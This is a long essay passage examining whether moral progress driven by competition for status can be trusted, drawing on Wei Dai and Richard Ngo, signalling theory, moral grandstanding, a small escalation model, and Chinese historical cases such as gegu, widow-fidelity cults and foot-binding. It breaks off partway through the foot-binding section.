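# Whether moral progress can be trusted when it is driven by competition for status

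## The question and the ideas it rests on

Moral progress is a change for the better in moral beliefs, norms or conduct, by a standard that has to be stated. The abolition of slavery is the usual example. People who bring about such changes, or join them early, often win admiration, and wanting admiration is a common reason for behaving well. Whether anyone can trust moral progress driven by this wish is partly a question for ethics, because it depends on which changes are improvements, and partly one for metaethics, the study of what moral judgements are and how people could know them to be true.

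Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written for many years about decision theory and the long-term future, argued around the end of March 2025 that competition for status drives human morality by default. In his account, people compete over some aspect of human values, often one that became prominent by historical accident, and the competition magnifies it, sometimes to an absurd degree. The competitors experience this as moral progress. His example was filial piety in China, which grew more extreme until people considered self-mutilation for a sick parent exemplary.

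Dai made this claim in a comment on Richard Ngo's shortform page, a running series of brief posts. Ngo is a former alignment and governance researcher at DeepMind and OpenAI who now works independently. He had sketched an ideology for a future in which some agents are far more capable than others. Under it, the strong would help the weak by giving them more power rather than by trying to improve their welfare, because a conqueror can always claim to be improving the welfare of the conquered. Dai asked what happens when the people who receive this power are in the middle of a moral competition.

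In reply, Ngo treated extreme morality as a failure of coordination. He pictures a mind as a coalition of parts with different aims, and in an extreme moralist one part has overridden the rest. In a group, people follow one another's lead until they reach a position that most, perhaps all, of them would not have chosen alone. He thought much of this would stop if people acted less from fear. Dai doubted that fear had much to do with it. He wrote that people with an extreme morality often go along wholeheartedly and believe they are simply being good. Ngo later answered that this was false. He thought the conflict was still there but harder to see, and compared Dai's claim to a dictator citing the cheering at a compulsory parade as evidence that his country has no internal conflict.

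Ngo and Dai offered only analogy and general observation, so their exchange leaves the point open. If Ngo is right, people inside an escalating competition have reservations that patient questioning might bring out. They may have none if Dai is right, and their sincerity would not show that the competition has left their values unchanged.

### Virtue as a source of standing

Status here means standing in the eyes of others that brings deference, admiration or influence. A status game is a shared set of rules by which members of a group gain or lose status. For example, a chess club ranks its members by results, while a congregation may rank its members, less openly, by generosity or hours spent in prayer. The same person can have high status in one group and none in the other. People can play a status game seriously, and without knowing they are playing.

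Dai's 2021 essay *Morality is Scary* quotes at length from *The Status Game*, a book by the British journalist Will Storr that sets out a view of morality Dai already held. Storr describes moral life as a virtue game, in which people use displays of morality to gain standing. He calls standing the "bribe" that gets people to put others' interests ahead of their own, and he thinks it is good that the bribe works, since it helps explain why billionaires pay for libraries and scholarships. It also works in private, because a person who does a good deed unseen can still enjoy the approval of an imagined audience.

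Storr's evidence includes a study of 11,672 organ donations in the United States, of which only 31 were anonymous. A woman who gives a kidney to her brother can hardly do it anonymously, so the count is weak evidence about motive unless we also know how many donors gave to strangers. Storr's broader claim, that approval helps sustain generosity, does not depend on this study.

Storr then makes a much stronger claim, that evolution supplied only a few vague instructions, such as to appear virtuous and to favour one's own group, and that shared imagination supplies the rest. On his account, this is why moral codes vary so much. Among the Malagasy of Madagascar, for example, it is taboo to eat a blind hen or to sleep facing west. It is also why reputations spoil so quickly. Marie Stopes, the birth control campaigner whom readers of *The Guardian* voted Woman of the Millennium, was an antisemite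 and a eugenicist, and Gandhi once wrote of black Africans with open contempt. Yet people see their own moral code as a fact of nature. Storr cites a study in which people thought God more likely to be able to change the laws of physics than to change moral facts.

Storr's examples show, at most, that people gain standing by meeting whatever moral demands their group makes. They do not show that competition raises those demands. A taboo on blind hens can stay the same for centuries while everyone who observes it keeps a good name. Dai's claim therefore needs separate evidence of moral escalation, which is the growth of a moral demand because people compete to exceed one another in meeting it.

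Storr holds that moral truths are acts of imagination. Dai does not go that far. He says he does not know what his values are or should be, and he wants to keep open the chance of finding out. His worry is hard to reconcile with Storr's conclusion, because if there were no standard outside the status games, no game could lead people away from anything they had reason to want. People have also disagreed widely about the shape of the earth, so the variety of moral codes does not prove that no such standard exists.

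Dai addressed the essay to researchers working on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act as people intend. He thought many of them assume that people suspect they are confused about morality and would gladly reason their way to better views. He believed this was true of moral philosophers and the researchers themselves, but of few others. One reader objected that philosophers also compete for status, in a group that awards it differently, and Dai agreed. The same reader raised a more serious objection, that people's values are largely genetic and fixed, and that social pressure changes only the values they pretend to have. Dai asked for the reasons behind this theory and received little more than references to work on signalling and self-deception. Even if the theory is correct, competition for status can still do harm by corrupting the values people profess, because laws and customs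 follow those values, and lawmakers' private doubts do little to help the people who live under them.

### A tool, a weapon and a game

In another comment, Dai listed three uses of morality, only one of which is gaining status. The first is as a tool for cooperation, which makes a group more successful. The second is as a weapon for coordinating attacks on rivals, for instance by raising a mob over a newly invented violation. The third is as a game in which ordinary people gain status by displaying virtue, and philosophers by displaying intelligence or wisdom.

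A single norm can help people cooperate, attack rivals and display their virtue at the same time. Suppose a village in a drought comes to condemn wasting water, which keeps the well from running dry. A family that has quarrelled with the baker then uses the norm against him, gathering the neighbours to denounce him for rinsing his flour trays, which nobody minded a week earlier. Other households let their gardens die and make sure visitors see the brown grass. When the rain returns, the village no longer needs the norm to protect the well, but the baker's enemies and the owners of the dead gardens still have a use for it, and they may well keep tightening it.

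The village would not necessarily do better without the competition, because pride in a brown lawn may be what saved the well. Ngo regards fear as the underlying mechanism of status-seeking that has gone too far, and recommends that people become less oriented towards status. Dai doubted that this was possible or wise, since concern for standing seems to him a main support of morality as it now works. If he is right, the problem is awkward, because the same motive that makes people take a norm too far also gets them to follow it at all.

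Dai applied the analysis to himself. He wrote that for most of his adult life he had belonged to LessWrong, an online forum whose members gain standing through careful and sceptical inquiry, often by pointing out where someone else has not been careful enough. He thought that he and the other members had been lucky enough to find the true form of moral progress, but admitted that from outside their status game must look as absurd as any other that had spiralled out of control. Ngo thought the forum had found one of several important routes to moral progress, and named political activism, psychology and emotional health as comparably important. Members of any other group could sincerely report the same confidence as Dai, so that confidence cannot show which group is right.

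### Moral progress, value drift and idealisation

The definition of moral progress has to state a standard, because the same change can be better by one standard and worse by another. When parents in a community stop beating their children, the change is progress if the standard is how much children suffer, and decline if the standard is obedience to elders. Leaving the standard unstated is usually harmless, but it matters in a moral competition because the competitors tend to take their standard from the competition itself. If they judge people by devotion to parents, every more extreme act of devotion counts as an improvement, and nobody using that standard can conclude that devotion has gone too far. This is one plausible reason why escalation would feel like progress to the competitors.

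Value drift is a change in what people value that is not caused by better reasons or information. A graduate takes a job for the salary and because the work is interesting. Ten years later, among colleagues who admire long hours, she feels ashamed to leave at five and thinks less of those who do. She has learned nothing new about the worth of long hours, and no argument has persuaded her. Competition for status can cause such a change, but so can rulers who stir up national feeling for their own ends and employers who gain from their staff's devotion. Value drift can also be for the better, as when someone becomes kinder by living among kind people.

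Idealisation corrects a person's values, for example by adding information, time and coherence. People often do this on a small scale. A man furious with his sister over their mother's will waits a month, reads the letters their mother left, hears his sister out, and asks himself whether he would accept the conduct he is planning if it came from her. What he wants after this has a better claim to be what he really values than what he wanted on the first evening. Philosophers extend the idea to a self with unlimited time and knowledge, and Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) extends it to humanity. Under CEV, a powerful AI would act on what people would want if they knew more and had developed further together. A person's or group's idealised values are the values they would hold after such a procedure. But the procedure has to start from the values people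 already have, which may include a wish for status.

### Cause, merit and detection

People arguing about status and morality easily confuse three questions: what causes a moral change, whether the change is an improvement, and whether we could find that out through any procedure of reflection. Dai's claim that competition drives morality is an answer to the first question, as is the economist Robin Hanson's view that much moral change resembles fashion. Both are easily mistaken for answers to the second.

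Suppose two rich families in a town give money to the public library, each announcing its gifts because the other has done so. Within twenty years, the townspeople think it disgraceful for a wealthy household not to give. Rivalry for status caused this new norm, but whether the norm is an improvement depends on other facts: whether the money goes to books and opening hours or to marble and portraits, what the families would otherwise have done with it, and whether poorer households ruin themselves trying to keep up. The same rivalry could therefore have good results in one town and bad results in another. Norms that originate in argument can also turn out badly. Dai himself lists social Darwinism, which applies natural selection to human society as though it were a moral guide, among the harms done by careless philosophical reasoning.

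The library example also makes the question about detection look easier than it is, because anyone can count loans. Many moral demands involve nothing comparable to count, so people who reflect on them have to rely on their own sense of what is right, which the rivalry may have formed. Dai once assumed that philosophers would gradually converge on moral truth if the world stayed stable and they had enough time, even if it took centuries. He became more pessimistic as he came to think that moral change often follows unstable dynamics that nobody understands well. Better tools for thinking may not help if people misuse them. For example, someone might ask an obedient AI to make him more moral, partly meaning that it should remove his doubts about what he already believes.

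Another obstacle is that talking about status usually lowers one's own, as Dai observed in a later discussion of how a society might cultivate reflection on its values. Few people want to admit that they hold a moral view partly to win a competition, so the subject tends to go unmentioned in the deliberations that need to take account of it. Dai thought this might be impossible to fix, whatever other advances philosophy and technology bring. That is a conjecture, and Storr, Hanson and Dai himself have discussed status openly, which counts somewhat against its strongest form. But a writer who discusses people's status motives in general risks much less than a campaigner who admits her own during a campaign.

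## How competition for status escalates a moral demand

Suppose a few members of a parish begin visiting the sick for two hours a week. The priest thanks them from the pulpit, and the other parishioners think well of them. Soon most of the parish visits for two hours, so doing it no longer distinguishes anyone. A retired teacher who wants to be among the most devoted goes for three. Others follow her, and eventually a woman who still goes for two seems half-hearted, although a few years earlier the same two hours made her an example to everyone. Children who grow up in the parish see adults visit for three hours and learn that decent people do this, and the most ambitious of them will go for four.

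The escalation in this story doesn't require anyone to lie or scheme. It could also have stopped at several points. The parish might have been content once everyone visited for two hours, or the children might have decided that their parents overdid it.

What a group admires can change quickly. In *Virtue signaling and moral progress*, the philosopher Westra gives the example of frequent flying, which used to suggest a glamorous, cosmopolitan life. Climate activists shamed frequent flyers and encouraged people to announce their pride in taking the train. People could then raise their standing by giving up flights or, with less effort, by criticising those who had not. Westra thinks many of the early campaigners were sincere, and that some who joined later wanted at least partly to look good. Air travel fell noticeably in several countries over the same period, though this does not show how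 much shame contributed.

### Costly signals

Parishioners cannot see how much anyone cares about the sick, so they judge by what people do. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, analysed the same problem in hiring, where an employer cannot see how productive an applicant will be and goes by education instead. In his example, some applicants will produce 1 unit and the rest 2. Getting y units of education costs a less productive applicant y, in money and effort, but costs a more productive one only y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone whose education reaches a certain bar and 1 to everyone else. If the bar is 1.5, only the more productive applicants get the education, because they spend 0.75 to gain 1, while the others would have to spend 1.5 for the same gain. The employer can then tell exactly which applicants are more productive, even though education in this example does not raise anyone's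 productivity.

This is costly signalling, which means showing a hidden quality by doing something that people without the quality would find too burdensome. If a display is equally burdensome for everyone, everyone has the same reason to make it, and it doesn't show who has the quality. In the parish, a third hour at the bedside works as a signal because a devoted visitor minds it less than an indifferent one. Spence adds that a student need not think of himself as signalling, and the same is true of the visitor.

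Signalling can be wasteful even when it works. Any bar between 1 and 2 sorts Spence's applicants perfectly, so raising it from 1.1 to 1.9 costs the more productive applicants more without giving the employer any more information. If the two groups are equally large, even the more productive would be better off if nobody signalled and the employer paid everyone the average of 1.5, because the education that earns them 2 costs them more than half a unit. Yet each applicant is acting rationally. Since many bars are possible, the one that a market settles on is partly arbitrary. This gives some support to Dai's suggestion that historical accident plays a large part in moral competition, although Spence's result concerns how much people have to signal, and Dai was speaking of which value they compete over.

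Spence's applicants, however, have no reason to go beyond the bar, since more education would cost them more and earn them nothing extra. His example explains how a demand can be higher than anyone benefits from, but not why it would keep rising. One possible reason is that the demand becomes easier to meet. If education became half as expensive for everyone, then by the same arithmetic a bar of 1.5 would stop working, because the less productive could reach it for 0.75, and the employer would need a bar above 2. A new bus route to the hospital might have the same effect on the parish, since the indifferent could then visit as easily as the devoted used to.

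Competition for rank is a more lasting cause of escalation. A parish cannot regard all its members as more devoted than average, whereas an employer can pay 2 to every applicant who reaches the bar. When the retired teacher adds an hour, everyone else looks slightly less devoted by comparison. They can recover only by adding an hour themselves, which puts her back where she started and gives her a reason to add another. Two countries in an arms race likewise end up with larger armies and the same balance between them.

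### Moral grandstanding

People also compete in what they say about morality, which usually takes less effort than spending an evening at a bedside. In *Moral Grandstanding*, the philosophers Tosi and Warmke (2016) use that term for contributions to public moral discussion that aim to convince others that the speaker is morally respectable. The wish for recognition need not be the speaker's only or strongest motive, but it must be strong enough that she would be disappointed to find that nobody had come to see her that way. Tosi and Warmke later wrote that some grandstanders only want to pass as decent members of their group, while others want prominence or a reputation as a moral sage. In the parish, the first kind would hurry to reach the norm and the second would try to exceed it.

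The ambitious cause what Tosi and Warmke call ramping up, in which people make stronger and stronger claims about the matter under discussion. In their example, Ann says that a senator has behaved badly and should be censured by the senate. Biff answers that anyone who really cared about justice would want the senator removed from office. Cal mentions his long record of fighting for social justice, suggests criminal charges, and asks whether anyone knows the relevant law. Biff and Cal may each have come to the discussion believing they were more committed to justice than most people, and agreeing with Ann would make them only her equals.

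Tosi and Warmke base their explanation on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's work on group deliberation. Most people want to hold a position their group admires, but they cannot know which position that is until others have spoken. They then adjust their own position to protect both their reputation and their self-image. Ann may well change her position too, now that censure sounds timid. Self-image matters to the dispute between Ngo and Dai because a person who changes her position to keep thinking well of herself may notice no conflict.

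Praise can escalate in the same way. If one speaker calls an act brave, another can show that she is more perceptive about virtue by calling it the most courageous act she has ever witnessed. *Why Honor Heroes?* (Dessalles, 2024) presents a model in which extreme altruism emerges as a by-product of self-promotion by those who praise it. A model can show only that such a process is possible. But if it does occur, the audience is also competing for status, and the parishioners who admire the teacher's third hour may be hoping to be admired for doing so.

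Tosi and Warmke call it "trumping up" when someone insists on a moral problem where there is none. A speaker who finds an injustice in something everyone else thinks harmless appears to have a keener moral sense than they do. Trumping up adds to the things people call wrong, whereas ramping up increases what they demand in response to a known wrong.

Ramping up is a pattern in what people say, so an observer can recognise it without knowing who is right. Cal may be ramping up even if the senator is a criminal. But to call a complaint trumped up, an observer must first decide that the thing complained of is harmless. The first people to object to a cruel custom claimed to see a wrong that their neighbours did not, and to those neighbours they must have seemed to be trumping up a charge. The concept of trumping up is therefore of little use for judging whether a new moral demand is an improvement,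 because one would have to answer that question before applying the concept.

Showing strong emotion is another way to compete. The psychologist Linda Skitka found that people with stronger moral convictions about an issue also react to it more emotionally. Outrage is therefore a fair sign of conviction, and people can exaggerate it to seem more convinced than they are. Tosi and Warmke predict that audiences will then find it harder to tell when outrage is a response to real injustice. In Spence's terms, outrage becomes too easy to fake to work as a signal. People with strong convictions may then need more extreme ways to show them, which would escalate the demand further.

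Westra raises a serious objection to this account. People want to look reasonable as well as righteous, and their listeners are good at finding fault with other people's arguments, so a speaker who makes wilder and wilder claims risks looking like a fool. Hypocrites run a similar risk. In 2020, when some companies and individuals with poor records on race declared support for the Black Lives Matter movement, critics posted reminders of those records with the question "This you?". When Cal asks about the law, a lawyer in the room might stop the ramping up by telling him that the senator has committed no crime. But Westra concedes that such checks may fail in polarised groups, where a speaker needs only the good opinion of her own side, which has little wish to find fault with her.

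It is also unclear how much harm grandstanding does. A reviewer in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* is sympathetic to the overall thesis of Tosi and Warmke's later book, *Grandstanding*, but unconvinced that grandstanding is a significant cause of the antagonism and polarisation they describe. Their 2016 article relies mainly on invented conversations and general findings in social psychology, which make it plausible that ramping up happens but give little idea of how often. Tosi and Warmke also allow that grandstanding sometimes does good, for instance by drawing attention to a neglected cause or giving a divided group a position to unite around.

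Motives are also hard to see. *Moral grandstanding in public discourse* compares grandstanding with lying, where two people can say the same untrue sentence but only the one who means to deceive is lying. For much the same reason, *Moral Grandstanding and the Norms of Moral Discourse* recommends that people generally respond to the content of a moral claim rather than guess why the speaker made it. This is good advice for anyone answering Cal, because grandstanders can speak the truth, as Tosi and Warmke (2020) accept in *Moralising to Impress*. But it does not remove the worry about escalation. Whether Biff or Cal is the vain one, the group has heard three proposals, each harsher than the one before, and the next speaker will start from the third.

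### How newcomers learn the raised norm

Tosi and Warmke mention a person with little experience of public discussion who watches grandstanders, concludes that this is the ideal way to talk about morality, and copies them in good faith. They treat her as an unusual case, but she matters for escalation because she passes on a standard that others raised by trying to impress, even though she has no wish to impress anyone herself.

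Westra explains such learning with Cristina Bicchieri's theory of social norms. Bicchieri defines a norm as something people prefer to follow on condition that they believe most of the people whose opinion matters to them follow it, and that most of those people think one ought to. Public moralising supplies evidence of both. A man who condemns a politician for taking money from oil companies may want his listeners to think well of him, but he also tells them what his group forbids. If many others join in, and people begin to suffer for disobeying, the listeners have good reason to conclude that the norm is in force. In the same way, a child in the parish learns from the three-hour visits, and from remarks about people who manage only two, without seeing the competition that added the third hour.

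A group can keep up a norm that none of its members believes in if each thinks the others do. Bicchieri calls this pluralistic ignorance, and it fits Ngo's view that a group can adopt a position that hardly anyone would have chosen alone. Such escalation may be fairly easy to undo, because people could discover in a few honest conversations that they all privately think three hours is too many. But if the children have come to believe in the three hours, as Dai's account implies, honest conversation will confirm the norm.

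### A small model of escalation

The model in this section is an illustration made for this text. It rests on no data, and it takes Dai's side on sincerity by supposing that people believe the standards they grow up with. Let x be the number of hours a week that a parishioner spends visiting the sick, and v the number that she sincerely thinks a good person should spend. She chooses x to maximise

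s(x − average x) − (c/2)(x − v)²

The term on the left is her gain in standing, which is s for every hour by which she exceeds the parish average. The term on the right is the cost of departing from what she thinks right. It grows with the square of the distance, so a small excess is easy and a large one hard. In a large parish her own hours hardly affect the average. A little more visiting therefore brings her standing at the rate s and costs her at the rate c(x − v), and she does best where the two rates are equal:

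x = v + s/c

If v is 2 and s/c is 1, she visits for three hours.

Everyone else reasons in the same way, so the average is also three hours, and she stands no higher than she would if they had all stayed at two. But the extra hour leaves each of them worse off by s²/(2c), or half a unit if s and c are both 1. No one gains by cutting back alone, because a parishioner who returned to two hours while the rest stayed at three would avoid that half-unit loss but lose a whole unit of standing.

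The next generation forms its standard partly from what it sees and partly from something that the competition does not touch. Let λ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight of average conduct, and let 1 − λ be the weight of the original standard, v₀:

new v = (1 − λ)v₀ + λ(average x)

The weight 1 − λ represents the anchor. An anchor is anything that pulls a value back when competition pushes it away. In the parish it might be natural sympathy, which tells people roughly how much company a sick person wants, or an old rule that people still read. When λ is below 1, the standard rises until each generation hands on the standard it received, which happens at

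v = v₀ + [λ/(1 − λ)](s/c)

With v₀ = 2 and s/c = 1, the standard, in hours a week, changes as follows:

| Weight of average conduct (λ) | At the start | After 1 generation | After 2 | After 5 | After 10 | Final level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 2.9 | 3.7 | 5.7 | 7.9 | 11 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 12 | none |

In every row, each generation sincerely holds the standard in the table and does one hour more. With λ at 0.9, a parishioner of the tenth generation believes that a good person visits for about eight hours a week. If she reads that the founders thought two hours enough, she will conclude that the parish has made moral progress. Her great-grandmother would have concluded the same, though she held a lower standard. None of them can discover the escalation by asking whether she sincerely holds her standard, because each of them does.

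The outcome depends heavily on the anchor. People want status equally in all three rows, but the standard stops rising at three hours in one, at eleven in another, and never in the last. Early generations would find it hard to tell which outcome lay ahead, because after one generation the standard is 2.9 hours with λ at 0.9 and 3 hours with no anchor. Ngo's advice that people should care less about status amounts to reducing s. With λ at 0.9, halving s would cut the eventual rise from nine hours to four and a half. Doubling the anchor from 0.1 to 0.2 would cut it to four without weakening the desire for status, which Dai thinks morality depends on.

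The burden of extra visiting restrains the parish less than one might expect. It keeps each generation within an hour of its own standard, but when the standard rises, people stop counting the hours needed to meet it as a burden, because they now think they owe them. Real visits also take time from a week of fixed length. Suppose that this adds a second burden of (k/2)x², whatever people believe. The standard then stops rising even if λ is 1, at s/k, which is ten hours if s is 1 and k is 0.1. Talk carries little of this second burden, which is a reason to expect demands on what people say to escalate further than demands on what they do.

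### Omissions from the model

All the parishioners in the model are alike, and none says that three hours is too many. Real groups have dissenters, and a few respected ones who refused to go beyond two hours could lower the average and make restraint respectable. But competition can also make dissent risky. Tosi and Warmke observe that grandstanders often declare their views self-evident and treat any doubt as a lack of moral feeling. Someone who thinks the sick would rather be left to sleep may then keep quiet.

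The model also contains only one parish. If a neighboring parish asks for less, people can compare the two, and those who are tired can leave. That might keep the demand from rising, or it might push it higher, since the people most likely to leave are those who visit least, and their departure raises the average among those who stay. The two parishes may also compete for a reputation for devotion.

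In the model, standing rises with every extra hour, so moderation brings no extra standing. Westra's argument implies that a real audience would begin to disapprove at some point, but whether this limits escalation depends on the standard the audience uses. Suppose people lose standing for straying far from the average, so that each parishioner's pay-off falls by (m/2)(x − average x)². This discourages each of them from visiting for longer than the others. But once everyone has adjusted to everyone else, they all visit for the same time, so the penalty is zero and they still visit for v + s/c hours, however large m is. An audience that uses a fixed standard, such as what the patients say they want, does restrain conduct. Westra's vigilant listeners can therefore stop an escalation if they test claims against the facts, as the lawyer would with Cal. If they only ask whether a claim sounds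 extreme by the group's current standards, they will accept more extreme claims as those standards shift.

In the model a standard can only rise or stay where it is, so it cannot produce the reversals familiar from fashion. The model also doesn't account for the possibility that the standard deserved to rise. The original standard, v₀, is only the parish's starting point, and two hours may have been far too few. If the sick are lonely and recover better in company, eleven hours may be closer to what the parish owes them, and a strong anchor would have kept the parish from finding that out. The equations are the same whether or not the rise was deserved, so someone would have to find out how the patients were doing to know which case it was.

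## Historical cases of escalation and reform

Dai's example of moral escalation is filial self-mutilation in China, which Chinese writers call gegu, literally "cutting the thigh". A grown child or a daughter-in-law cut a piece of flesh from the thigh or arm, cooked it, and fed it to a sick parent as medicine. In *Bodies of Sanctity*, Yu (2006) gives two rival accounts of the practice's origin. One traces it to a pharmacopoeia of 739 that recommended human flesh as a remedy, and the other to Buddhist scriptures. According to one scripture, a child who cut off his own flesh three times a day for an aeon to feed his mother would not have repaid a single day of her love.

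The official history of the Tang dynasty (618–907) records three cases of gegu, and the histories of later dynasties record more. By the Ming dynasty (1368–1644) the practice was widespread, among Muslims, Mongols and Manchus as well as Chinese, and popular literature praised it. *A Study on the Behavior of Cutting One's Thigh Flesh for Healing* (2025), which draws on local chronicles from Beijing, found it across social classes under the Ming and the Qing (1644–1911). But chroniclers wrote down what they admired, so the increase in recorded cases may partly reflect growing admiration for the practice.

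T'ien Ju-k'ang's *Male Anxiety and Female Chastity* (1988) cites a local history in which 97 women of one region practised gegu and eight reportedly died of infection. As a boy, T'ien persuaded two women over eighty to tell him how they had done it. One would say only that she had tied up the skin with string. The other, a relative of his, described the whole operation, including the eyebrow tweezers and scissors she used, on condition that he publicise her noble act if he ever became a famous writer. She may have cut her arm purely out of love, but decades later she still wanted people to know about it.

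Yu's later book, *Sanctity and Self-Inflicted Violence in Chinese Religions, 1500-1700* (2012), argues that such acts were public and followed a script. In Spence's terms, gegu was a costly signal, because anyone could claim to love a parent but few would cut their own arm with scissors unless they did.

### When the state stopped honouring gegu

Chinese governments had rewarded exemplary conduct since the Later Han dynasty (25–220). *Manchu Widows and Ethnicity in Qing China* (Elliott, 1999) lists the rewards: an imperial patent, an honorific tablet, release from labour service and, under the Qing, money for a memorial arch. Yu, following T'ien, reports that the first Ming emperor rewarded three people for gegu in 1394 and prohibited the practice a year later.

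The *Ming History*, the dynasty's official chronicle, describes a milder ruling, dated 1394, and the crime that provoked it. A man named Jiang Bo'er had cut flesh from his side for his sick mother. When this failed, he vowed to a mountain god that he would sacrifice his son if she recovered. She did, and he killed the three-year-old boy. The emperor had Jiang flogged and banished. Officials at the Ministry of Rites then advised that people might still cut their flesh as a last resort, but that the state should stop honouring them for it. They blamed ignorant people who wanted to astonish their neighbours, win official honours and escape labour service. They thought people had gone from cutting the thigh to cutting the liver, and from there to killing their children.

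These officials had reached much the same conclusion six centuries before Dai. But they offered only a summary and one horrifying case, and they had their own reason to suspect people whose honours excused them from working for the state. Jiang seems mainly to have wanted his mother to live. His crime shows how far a person could go while believing himself a good son, but it is poor evidence that he was trying to outdo anyone.

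The ruling did not end gegu, as T'ien met his two informants more than five hundred years later. The Star's *Why ancient Chinese folk custom involved cutting thigh flesh* (2026) describes a later period when the government endorsed the custom and it became a path to social mobility and a good marriage, though this short newspaper item gives no figures. The esteem of neighbours and local historians was apparently enough to keep the practice going when the court disapproved.

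In the model of escalation, one possible anchor is an old rule that people still read, and China had such a rule against gegu. The *Classic of Filial Piety*, which schoolboys learned by heart, teaches that people receive their bodies from their parents and must not injure them. The Tang scholar Han Yu objected to gegu on similar grounds, and asked why the state should put a mark of honour on the gate of someone who had mutilated himself. The rule did not stop gegu, perhaps because a child who broke such a well-known rule for a parent's sake seemed all the more devoted.

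A simpler explanation is that people believed the broth worked. If so, cutting one's arm was like donating a kidney, and better information would have corrected their medical mistake without any change in their values. This belief helps explain why the act looked filial, but not why T'ien's relative wanted publicity or why the state gave prizes for a cure. Gegu faded in the twentieth century, when modern medicine and fierce criticism of the traditional family arrived in China together, so its disappearance does not show which mattered more.

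### The cult of the faithful widow

In 1435 a peasant woman surnamed Qian, from Changshu county in the Yangtze delta, hanged herself beside her husband's body. *Shrines, Governing-Class Identity, and the Cult of Widow Fidelity in Mid-Ming Jiangnan* (Carlitz 1997) traces how educated men retold and commemorated her death. Ji Chi, an education official, wrote an account in which the dying husband tells her that she may remarry and she replies that no woman can serve two husbands. A poet, Gong Xu, then told what seems to be the same story in verse. In 1498 the county magistrate, Yang Ziqi, and a retired official, Zhou Mu, built her a shrine with sacrifices every spring and autumn. They had the poem carved in stone without its last stanza, in which Gong Xu accused the rich of flaying the poor and buying themselves titles of virtue.

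Carlitz shows how much these men had to gain. Ji Chi won a reputation as a writer. Gong Xu's sympathy for poor widows strengthened his standing as a defender of the common people. Putting a shrine on the official roll required a petition through the provincial authorities to the capital, which was a good way for a magistrate to attract his superiors' notice. Yang went on to high office, and Carlitz suggests that he may also have found a teaching post for the man who wrote a note to accompany the poem. She does not treat any of them as frauds, and there is no need to, since Yang tore down unorthodox shrines and coached students for their examinations with the same zeal.

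The woman in the earlier parish model gives up her own evening to visit the sick for a third hour, but the men of Changshu gained credit from someone else's sacrifice. This removes one of the ordinary limits on competition, because people who praise a suicide do not grow tired or run out of money as the standard rises.

The standard of fidelity expected of widows rose. Prominent women of the Southern Song (1127–1279) remarried without apology, and the few surviving local histories from that period rarely list faithful widows. By the late 1400s almost every local history had such a list. The one for Changshu named 51 women in 1499, and the 1539 edition added nearly 50. Carlitz also found about a hundred shrines to Confucian worthies in 21 local histories covering the years up to 1550. Only ten of the new shrines were for women, and they honoured twenty women. Of the fifteen whose stories survive,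 thirteen had died: five while resisting rape, three to avoid remarriage, two to follow their husbands, and three to share the martyrdom of a loyal official. Widows who lived on outnumbered suicides by two to one in the local histories, so the men who built shrines were choosing the most extreme cases.

State policy was more moderate. The regulations the Ming inherited rewarded women over fifty who had been widows for at least twenty years, so fidelity was judged by how long a woman had maintained it. Emperors and officials were uneasy about rewarding young women for killing themselves, but the court approved local petitions to build shrines to them.

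Qian's own view is lost. Carlitz notes that a poor widow without children faced destitution or a second marriage that amounted to a sale, and that either might have made death attractive. She doubts that Qian thought mainly in the Confucian terms that Ji Chi attributed to her. This supports Ngo in his dispute with Dai, since the record of Qian's wholehearted devotion comes from men who benefited from it. The case of T'ien's proud relative supports Dai, but neither woman can represent the thousands of others.

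### More honours and fewer deaths

Under the Qing, the honours became far more common. Elliott counted the faithful widows whom the court recognised in the Eight Banners, the hereditary military organisation of the Manchus and their allies:

| Reign | Widows recognised | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| Shunzhi (from 1653) | 142 | 16 |
| Kangxi (1662–1722) | 1,669 | 27 |
| Yongzheng (1723–1735) | 1,223 | 94 |
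| Qianlong (1736–1795) | 12,402 | 207 |

Fewer Manchu widows killed themselves over the period these figures cover, although the figures alone look like runaway escalation. This was partly because custom changed. Elliott traces the early suicides to an Inner Asian tradition separate from the Chinese one. Emperors also discouraged the practice. In 1688 the Kangxi emperor stopped honouring widows who followed their husbands in death, and in 1728 the Yongzheng emperor reminded widows of their duties to the living. Both policies had exceptions. Still, more women met the standard while it became less deadly, which suggests that those who award honour can sometimes make a competition safer.

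The honours also lost value as they became common. According to Elliott, their social prestige had declined by the late eighteenth century, and many local histories eventually reduced the widows' stories to lists of names. The historian Mark Elvin compared the system after 1845 to an assembly line. The ambitious parishioners did more when an honour lost value, but people can also lose interest in it, and the model does not include that possibility.

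Status is only one explanation for the cult of chaste widows. Laws of the early 1300s, made under Mongol rule, took away much of a widow's freedom to leave with her property, so she would have had less to bring to a second marriage. T'ien emphasised the feelings of scholars who had failed in their careers and came to see the suffering widow as a symbol of their own lost opportunities. *Chaste Widowhood* (Xue, 2026) proposes that population growth encouraged the cult, because honouring widows who did not remarry could hold down the number of births. Using genealogies and Ming court records, Xue found that a doubling of the local male population was associated with about 8 per cent more cases of honoured women.

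That is a small increase. If the number of cases had merely kept pace with the population, it would have doubled too, so the result does not by itself show that the average widow came under more pressure. Xue also found that the relationship was no stronger where the state had greater reach, which counts against the idea that the court created the cult by paying for it. Carlitz likewise attributes much of the initiative to local notables and ambitious magistrates.

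The early Republic continued to award the honours to chaste widows after the empire fell. In 1918 the writers Hu Shi and Lu Xun attacked the cult of chastity in the magazine *New Youth*. Lu Xun asked what harm a widow did to the country by remarrying, and why the duty of chastity fell on women alone. Neither question depended on new facts, but the audience had changed. Among students who admired modern ideas, a writer could now gain standing by attacking the cult, much as Ji Chi had by promoting it.

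### The end of foot-binding

For centuries, Chinese mothers bound their daughters' feet, usually starting when the girls were between five and eight. They bent the small toes under the sole and wrapped the foot tightly for years, aiming for a length of about ten centimetres. Yu, drawing on the historian Dorothy Ko, describes bound feet as a mark of rank. People thought them civilised and beautiful, and mocked women with natural feet as "big feet". Yu leaves the practice out of his study of self-inflicted violence because the girls did not do it to themselves and were too young to understand its meaning. The girls bore the pain, and their families judged the result and hoped it would lead to a better marriage.

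In *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation* (1996), the political scientist Gerry Mackie explained why foot-binding persisted and why it ended suddenly. He argued that it had become a convention, which each family followed because the others did. A family that didn't bind its daughter's feet risked leaving her without a husband, even if every other family in the district secretly disliked binding too.

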